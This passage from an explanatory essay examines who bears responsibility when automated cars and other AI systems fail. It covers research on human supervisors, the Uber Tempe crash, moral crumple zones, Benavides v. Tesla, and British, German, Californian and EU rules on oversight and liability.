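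They reply that the second company owes an explanation in any case, but can be blamed only if it can neither justify nor excuse the omission. It could have an excuse if nobody could reasonably have expected it to think of drains. This distinction is right, but it may be hard to apply after a crash, when the missing case looks obvious. Dated drafts of the agenda and earlier inspection reports would help, because they show what the company knew at the time.

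Luck can also affect who gets blamed within a company. The engineer who wrote the agenda may have had to work within limits set by her employer or a regulator. Longo warns that unless an organisation makes each role's responsibilities explicit, blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system. In a taxi company, that could be a remote worker who had never seen the agenda but was watching the car on a screen when it hit the cyclist.

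## What experiments and accidents show about human supervisors

A supervisor may watch an automated car brake correctly for hundreds of cyclists before it fails to brake for one. She then has to notice the failure and act, perhaps within a second or two. Companies that test automated cars often rely on supervisors to do this, so it matters whether people are able to do it.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

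Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less carefully than one should, usually because it seldom goes wrong. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, cites evidence of complacency from simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aircraft crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so making a system more reliable can make its supervisor less likely to notice when it fails. The NTSB concludes that humans are very poor at monitoring automated systems.

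One likely reason is that inattention usually has no consequences. If a supervisor looks away for five seconds and the car is still driving well when she looks back, she has no reason to think she made a mistake.

Drivers who have to keep watching the road can lapse in the same way. *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, an older review by Banks, Shaw and Large, describes the driver who died in the 2016 Autopilot crash. His car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute journey, although Tesla's display told drivers to keep them there at all times.

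Automation bias is a related problem, in which people follow a machine's recommendation despite good evidence that it is wrong. For example, a radiologist might notice a shadow on a scan but dismiss it because the software marked the scan as clear. Looking at the scan for longer might not help, because she has already seen the shadow.

### How long it takes to take over

A Level 3 car relies on a person to take over when it signals. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these handovers and defines takeover time as the interval between the car's signal and the driver's first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way down.

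An analysis of 520 cases found that drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over from the automated system, during which a car at 30 mph travels about 36 metres. But the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so no single figure describes drivers in general. Data from four manufacturers on 1,143 takeovers in real cars gave a much shorter average of 1.14 seconds. Those drivers were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, in which case the figure is a poor guide to how quickly a car owner who has been watching a film would take over.

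Takeover times also depend on the situation. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took an average of 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Older drivers were slower than younger ones in one study but not in another.

Designers cannot rely on average response times, because some drivers take much longer than most. The studies that Liang and colleagues compare recommend warning drivers 5 to 15 seconds before they must take over, which is on average about 6 seconds longer than drivers took to respond. Much earlier warnings may not help, because drivers can mistake them for false alarms.

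Drivers can respond before they have regained full control. Banks and colleagues cite evidence that drivers can take 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after partial automation hands back the car.

Actual cars do not always give a few seconds' warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two vehicles in situations they could not handle. On average, one issued its takeover request 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver who waited for the request would almost certainly be too late. She could prevent the accident only if she was already watching the road, and complacency makes that less likely.

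The same is true of the supervisor in the cyclist example. The cyclist swerves without warning, so her legal or contractual duty to intervene does little to protect him unless she has already seen him and has her foot near the brake.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car was approaching at about 45 mph. Its human supervisor, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

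The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The NTSB used the car's records to reconstruct what happened next:

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it expected her to go | What the car did about her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction | Nothing |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | Nothing |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | Nothing |
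| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Nothing |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Nowhere or along the next lane | Nothing |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | Nothing |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Nothing |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Recognised an emergency but held back from braking |
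| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not tell that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its supervisors to expect them.

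Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software waited while it checked the hazard or the supervisor took over, but it did not alert her when the delay began. If braking within the software's limit could not prevent the collision once the delay ended, the car would sound an alarm and slow down gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

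The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber's software switched it off because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but it suggests that an ordinary version of the car might have saved her.

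Vasquez looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked only after the impact. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads that evening. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road without incident.

Accounts differ on what she was looking at. The NTSB found that she had put her personal phone at the bottom of the centre console and that it was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records did not support this. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was instead looking at an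 Uber messaging program on a work phone on her knee. Even by her lawyers' account, she was not watching the road.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. This is plausible, since Uber's rules required supervisors to keep their hands near the wheel and a foot over the brake. But the average takeover time in the research falls within that range, so even a fairly attentive supervisor might not have responded in time.

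Uber had made such attention less likely. Its test cars used to carry two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. About five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it test more cars. It had cameras facing the supervisors but rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no sign that it had ever checked Vasquez's. Even so, in less than a year it had caught 18 supervisors breaking its rule against using phones, so it had good reason to expect that others were doing the same.

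### The moral crumple zone

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, inadequate oversight of supervisors and weak safeguards against complacency. It also listed Arizona's lax oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs. Marc Green, who writes on human error, finds this ranking inexplicable, because the report describes the loss of vigilance as a predictable effect of the job. By law, however, the NTSB doesn't assign blame, so naming Vasquez's failure as the probable cause doesn't mean it judged her the most to blame.

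Prosecutors did have to decide whom to charge. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but did not explain why. The case then went back to the first office. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, reports that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family and Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020.

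In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR reports that the prosecutor told the judge Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber should share the blame because it put her in the car without a second employee.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) has a term for what may have happened here. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human closest to an automated system absorbs the blame when the whole system fails, which protects the technology and, in practice, often the company behind it. Memex's newspaper column *Moral crumple zones* applies the term to Vasquez, to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and to the pilots of an Air France plane.

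The Tempe case fits this description in one respect, because only the person in the driver's seat was convicted of a crime. The engineers who chose to delay the braking and the managers who chose to remove the second person also contributed to Herzberg's death, but prosecutors charged none of them.

But a moral crumple zone, as the column explains it, involves wrongly blaming someone who had little control. Vasquez could have stopped the car by pressing a pedal, and it would have responded at once. She had completed three weeks of training and knew she was supposed to watch the road. If she was watching television, her failure was more than the lapse of attention anyone might have after a dull half-hour. It seems fair to give her some of the blame.

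It seems unfair that she was the only one to face criminal punishment. Her guilt does not make Uber's conduct any better. After the crash, Uber put two people in each car again, installed cameras that reported inattention immediately, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and removed the one-second delay. It could have taken most of these precautions earlier.

A supervisor who was watching the road would be a clearer case of a moral crumple zone. Suppose she sees the cyclist swerve and brakes at once, but half a second too late. If the company then cites the contract that made her responsible for intervening, she would take the blame for something she could not have prevented.

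### How onlookers divide the blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) surveyed people about hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. People put more blame on whichever had made a mistake, and on the human if both had. In the Tempe crash, both Vasquez and the software failed.

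Later studies have found mixed results. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) cites two studies of autonomous vehicles in which people blamed humans less than the systems. In a healthcare study, people blamed both about equally, and in a farming study, they blamed a robot less than a human or a company that made the same decision.

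Carro and Lagnado's own experiments concern theft rather than driving. In their stories, an AI system hacks into bank accounts and people lose money. What varies is whether the user or the AI chose the goal of making money and the method of hacking. About 160 people rated how much each was to blame, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Who made the choices | Average blame for the AI | Average blame for the user |
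|---|---|---|
| The user chose both the goal and the method | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The user chose the goal, and the AI chose the method | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The AI chose both | 73.2 | 49.4 |

The results change greatly when the AI chooses the method, but hardly change further when it also chooses the goal. A passenger in a driverless taxi chooses the destination and leaves the manoeuvres to the car, which resembles the middle row. If the results apply to driving, onlookers would blame the car that hit the cyclist more than its passenger.

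When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the human did what the AI had done, people consistently saw the human as more of a cause than they had seen the AI. When the story included the developer, people saw the developer as a major cause too. They then attributed less to the user, but no less to the AI.

That last result matters for the taxi company. Adding the developer did not make the AI seem less of a cause, as it should have if people blamed the AI only because the story mentioned nobody else who could have designed it badly. People may think of the AI as a separate culprit, at least when it chooses illegal methods by itself.

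None of this shows that the AI is blameworthy. The participants gave the AI a number because the researchers asked for one, and some may have meant only that the software was at fault, as one might blame a faulty boiler for a fire. Others may have assumed that the AI knew what it was doing, and about a quarter of the explanations in the first experiment mentioned intention or foreseeability. But people's belief that a machine has knowledge or control, let alone moral understanding, does not give it those capacities.

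The surveys are better evidence of what may happen after a crash. Jurors and journalists probably share the respondents' intuitions. Those who follow them could blame a supervisor too heavily when both she and the car fail, and could blame the car when they should blame the company that designed it.

### When the supervisor has only one option

One way to protect people from a supervisor's mistakes is to let the machine restrict what she can do. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how such restrictions affect the supervisor. They asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each watched ten videos of flights in which something went wrong, such as a change in the weather or a broken camera, and had up to seven seconds to choose a response.

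The screen always displayed six possible actions. Some participants could select any of them. For others, an AI system had disabled the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or only one. Participants could also reject every action. In the first nine flights, the AI left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone would experience at least one. Afterwards, participants rated how responsible they, the system and its developer were for "the crash of the drone".

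People with one option made the fastest and most accurate decisions. They also felt less responsible than the others, saw themselves as less of a cause of the crash, and reported knowing less about it. Accuracy and felt responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six options.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the groups rated the AI's responsibility differently. According to the abstract, the groups did not differ in how responsible they held the AI or the developer. The results section also reports no difference for the developer, but it reports a statistically significant effect for the AI, with a difference between people who had one option and those who had six. It does not make clear which group held the AI more responsible. The study is therefore poor evidence about whether supervisors with fewer choices shift responsibility to the machine.

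The gain in accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds. In the first nine flights, people with only one option could not choose a wrong action, because the AI had removed all the wrong ones. The result shows that this AI, which the researchers had made perfect, was better than untrained people. It does not show what happens when the AI removes the only safe option.

Nobody could have saved the drone in the last flight, yet people with six options felt more responsible than people with one. They may have thought that a different choice would have worked. But they had also made more mistakes in the earlier flights, and may have had those crashes in mind when they answered. Either way, feeling responsible is an unreliable sign of having had control, and a company could exploit this by giving supervisors choices that make no difference.

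Faas and colleagues warn against pseudo-choices. Participants could reject every action, but that option seems to have been a pseudo-choice because doing nothing could not solve the problem. They used it in fewer than 2% of decisions. A supervisor who can only approve or reject a machine's proposal may face a pseudo-choice too, if rejecting the proposal would leave an aircraft to crash.

The experiment still suggests a conflict between preventing crashes and giving the human supervisor a useful role. A company might keep a supervisor to catch the machine's mistakes, or to ensure that somebody is responsible for what it does. If the machine leaves her one option and rejecting it achieves nothing, she can't do either. The drone may crash less often, but her main remaining use could be to take the blame. In this study, giving participants two or more options kept them from feeling less responsible,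 but it didn't improve their decisions.

Whether the restriction is worth it depends on how much the supervisor could have contributed. In Tempe, Uber did the opposite of the AI in the experiment. It held back the car's braking to give a person the chance to act, and she was not looking. For decisions that take a second, it is probably safer to let the car brake and accept that the people who designed and approved the braking system are responsible for it, not the supervisor. She could still be responsible for decisions she has time to make, such as refusing to take the car out when low sun is likely to blind its cameras.

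## How law and practice divide responsibility

Whether a supervisor commits an offence by failing to brake depends first on whether the law required her to watch. Legal systems differ on that duty, on whom the state can penalise when an automated car drives badly, and on who compensates an injured cyclist.

### Britain puts a company in the driver's place

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers the division of responsibility unusually fully. Before the government can authorise a vehicle, it must be satisfied that the vehicle can travel safely and legally, in specified places and circumstances, with nobody monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". A car that is safe only because someone is ready to take the wheel fails this test, as Uber's test car in Tempe would have.

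Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally a company, with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to the standard. The UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence on how to apply the Act, explains that this entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The entity must be of good repute, competent, and able to afford software updates and any penalties.

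Some self-driving cars will still need a person inside. She is the driver until she switches the self-driving feature on, and then she becomes the "user-in-charge". She must be awake, sober, licensed and in the driving seat, but she doesn't have to watch the road. She may use the car's built-in screen but not her phone. Under Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, she commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, so prosecutors cannot charge her with careless driving if it hits a cyclist.

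This immunity has limits. The car may issue a "transition demand", which gives her a set period to take over. If she does not, she becomes responsible for its driving when the period ends. However, the car must be able to deal safely with a user who does not respond, and she keeps her immunity if the offence results from its failure to do that. She also loses immunity if she deliberately tampers with the equipment to make the feature work where the government has not authorised it.

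The Act also covers a late handover. Suppose the car pulls into the cyclist's path and returns control to the driver one second before the collision. She commits the offence only if her own driving in that second fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver. This rule removes much of what Elish calls the moral crumple zone.

She is still at legal risk, because in a criminal trial she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that no transition period had run out. The evidence is likely to be in the car's records, which the company may hold.

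The other danger is that the transition period may be too short. An international regulation on automated lane keeping requires at least 10 seconds, but the Act sets no minimum. Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time, but the evidence that Banks and colleagues cite suggests that drivers can need much longer to steer steadily again. A user could therefore be legally responsible for the driving long before she can steer steadily. The draft safety principles in the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) do not cover handovers, which the government plans to address elsewhere.

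If nobody in the car is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. Anyone who runs a car with neither a driver nor a licensed operator commits an offence. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the car kills someone.

The main sanctions for the bad driving itself are regulatory. The government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation if, among other grounds, the vehicle "has committed a traffic infraction". The company, not the car, bears the consequences. Parliament used "traffic infraction" because it needed a term for driving that would be an offence if a person did it, so the wording is not evidence that the car is a moral agent.

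Companies and their managers can also commit crimes such as withholding safety information from the government. In the case of the known defect, the company could face prosecution if it had hidden its tests in low sun. In the case of the car that worked as designed, there would probably be nobody to prosecute. Regulations may also require a company to name a person who agrees to be responsible for the information it provides. She would partly satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, because she would know that she had to answer for that information. But she could become a scapegoat if her colleagues kept the test results from her.

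If an insured car injures someone while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim without waiting for any of this, and can then recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else who is liable. Overall, the British design is close to Nyholm's view that responsibility follows supervision and control. It leaves Danaher's retribution gap open, since an injured cyclist who wants someone punished may not be satisfied by a suspended authorisation.

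Most of this is not yet operating. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that the permit rules for automated passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026. But the government cannot authorise a vehicle under the Act until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and its consultation on the draft ran until September. According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027. Companies are preparing pilot services in the meantime, but the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (October 2026) reports that nobody had yet launched a fully driverless passenger service in Europe.

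### Germany and California

Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless cars in approved areas since 2021. Each car must have a "technical supervisor", a human who does not have to watch it continuously. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the car could pass only by breaking a traffic rule, the car must stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. The supervisor then decides whether to allow the manoeuvre, and must also be able to switch the car off.

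This job suits a person much better than the one in Tempe did. The car has already stopped, so she has time to think, and if she refuses the proposal, the car stays where it is. Her choice is therefore not one of the pseudo-choices Faas and colleagues warn about. The design fits the account of meaningful human control fairly well, because she controls the decisions a person can make in time, while designers and regulators control the braking.

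The law also requires manufacturers to install a safety function that makes the car reject any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people. The rejection comes from this requirement, although it looks like disobedience on moral grounds.

The keeper of the car, usually its owner, is liable for injuries whether or not anyone was at fault, and must buy insurance that also covers the supervisor. The insurance does not protect the supervisor from prosecution if her negligence causes a death. She is most at risk of prosecution if she approves a manoeuvre based on poor images or has to deal with several stopped cars at once.

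California's rules focus on the company that holds the permit. It must monitor the status of its driverless cars and keep a communication link with them, but nobody has to watch the road for them. For years, police had no clear way to ticket a car without a driver. Since July 2026, a state law, AB 1777, has allowed an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule to send the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The notice is not a fine, but the Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict or suspend a company's permit.

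The company must also show that it could pay $5 million in damages, though an injured cyclist may still have to prove in court that the company is liable. Like the British Act, these rules resemble Nyholm's view. Under them, remote staff have less to fear from the traffic police than from their own employer, which has a motive to blame a worker when its permit is at risk.

| Design | Who has to watch the road | Who faces penalties for bad driving | Who pays the victim |
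|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, with a user-in-charge | Nobody while the feature is on | The company; the user after a missed handover | The car's insurer, which can recover from others |
| Britain, without one | Nobody continuously; the operator must detect problems | The company, or the operator if it breaches its licence | The car's insurer, which can recover from others |
| Germany | Nobody continuously; the technical supervisor answers the car's requests | Anyone who breached their own duties | The keeper's insurer |
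| California, driverless | Nobody continuously; the company monitors the car's status | The company | Whoever is liable, usually the company or its insurer |
| Level 2 car in the United States | The driver | The driver | The driver, and the manufacturer if the car was defective |

### What remote staff may do

The UK government distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. A remote assistant can tell the car what an object is or suggest a path. This task should not be critical to safety, and the automated system should keep final responsibility for how the car drives. A remote driver steers and brakes. That could be useful for moving a faulty car to the roadside at low speed, but connection delays and the driver's poor sense of the car's surroundings make it risky.

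Waymo describes its remote staff as assistants who answer questions from its cars. In January 2026, according to a preliminary NTSB report, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a question about whether the bus's warning signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October 2025 into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, and Waymo had recalled its software that December.

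Children's safety can depend on identifying a bus's signals correctly, even though this sounds like the sort of minor task the British government has in mind. Calling the task assistance does not make it less critical. If the system has final responsibility, the company has to explain why one mistaken answer was enough to send the car past the bus. Otherwise, the assistant becomes the nearest person to blame, although she never controlled the car.

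### *Benavides v. Tesla*

American courts have more experience with Level 2 cars, whose drivers must watch the road. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

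The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts as they stood before the trial, many of which favour Tesla. McGee accepted that it was his job to watch the road and that he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. About a minute before the crash, the display had warned him that the cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. The victims' experts conceded that he might have been distracted by his phone in a car without Autopilot.

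Other facts count against Tesla. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Tesla told drivers in its manual to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let them switch it on elsewhere. In three months, Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

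The lockouts are probably the most damaging evidence because they make it hard for Tesla to call his inattention unexpected, though they do not prove that a stricter system would have kept his eyes on the road that evening. According to WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, a defence-side commentary, the main questions at trial were whether the design was defective because drivers could use Autopilot in unsafe conditions without adequate monitoring, and whether Tesla's marketing justified punitive damages.

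In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports that the jury valued the suffering of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million. Tesla's share of that is about $19.5 million, the figure Insurance Journal (2026) gives for her estate. Tesla also owed Angulo $23.1 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing its total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the victims, and Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

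Tesla argued afterwards that McGee deserved all the blame and that carmakers do not insure the world against reckless drivers. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's request to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence more than supported it. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. In July, the Chamber and other business groups urged the appeal court to throw out the award, arguing among other things that the law should not require carmakers to adopt non-standard features.

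The verdict is close to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's judgement of the 2016 Autopilot crash, that a driver can be at fault for not watching while the company is at fault for a design that allows it. It differs from the Tempe prosecution, in which only the supervisor was convicted, although a civil jury has a different task from a prosecutor. The jury divided 100% of the responsibility between a man and a company, leaving none for Autopilot itself.

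Drivers may still bear most or all of the responsibility for a crash. McGee bore two-thirds. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a driver who crashed into a Texas family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that he had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. McGee had also pressed the accelerator, but never more than a fifth of the way down, and both sides agreed that Autopilot was still partly working.

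Britain is trying to prevent the misunderstanding earlier. From 7 January 2027, companies may not use words such as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous" to market a car to British users unless the government has authorised it as able to drive itself. Simmons & Simmons's list of restricted words does not include "Autopilot". But a broader offence covers any marketing likely to make people think that an unauthorised car can safely drive itself, so Tesla's use of the name could still be illegal.

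### Oversight and compensation in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

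These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Article 14 will not apply directly to cars, because they have their own approval laws, but the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes rules on AI under those laws.

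The article is much like the idea of meaningful human control, since both depend on whether the person can actually do anything. The article's weak point is automation bias. A radiologist who has taken a course on it may still defer to the software when it is wrong, and the hospital could then use her training certificate to argue that the mistake was hers alone.

The new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation. It treats software as a product and will apply to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release. A manufacturer that still controls the software through updates cannot escape liability just because the defect appeared later.

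The directive therefore gives a practical answer to Matthias in the case of the learned delay. Even if nobody could have predicted that the car would wait at the drain, the manufacturer may have to pay, and the cyclist does not first have to identify who was at fault. He can also ask a court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, which might show why the car waited. But the manufacturer may have a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country has removed that defence.

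A case like *Benavides* could also end differently under the directive. If a defect and a driver's carelessness together injure a bystander, the manufacturer owes the bystander full compensation, not just a third of it. The manufacturer may then try to recover part of the money from the driver.

### Prescriptions and weapons

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments from a short list of creams and gels. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the system's decisions after it has made them. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

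The physician is in the loop at first and later inspects records, much as Baum and colleagues recommend for AI agents. Loosening supervision this way is reasonable for acne treatment, because a patient can usually stop using the wrong cream, but it would be reckless for automated braking.

If the system made a particular serious mistake with one patient in 200, the mistake would have about a 61% chance of never appearing among the first 100 patients and an 8% chance of never appearing among the first 500. At the first stage, the physician may approve a bad prescription because the system is nearly always right. Later, she may have to answer for a patient whose file was never in her sample. The fair course would be to hold her responsible for how well she reviewed the files she saw, and the company and the state responsible for the size of the sample.

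Rules for autonomous weapons are at a much earlier stage. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text. The governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, and the United States had proposed a slower process leading to a nonbinding agreement.

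There is no treaty text yet to compare with Sparrow's demand that someone be able to answer for each death, or with the requirement of meaningful human control. An officer who has a few seconds to approve a target chosen by software may be in no better position than a supervisor with one button, even though a rule that a person must approve every target would appear to satisfy both requirements. The existing laws of war apply to her, but no treaty on autonomous weapons guarantees her enough time or information to decide.
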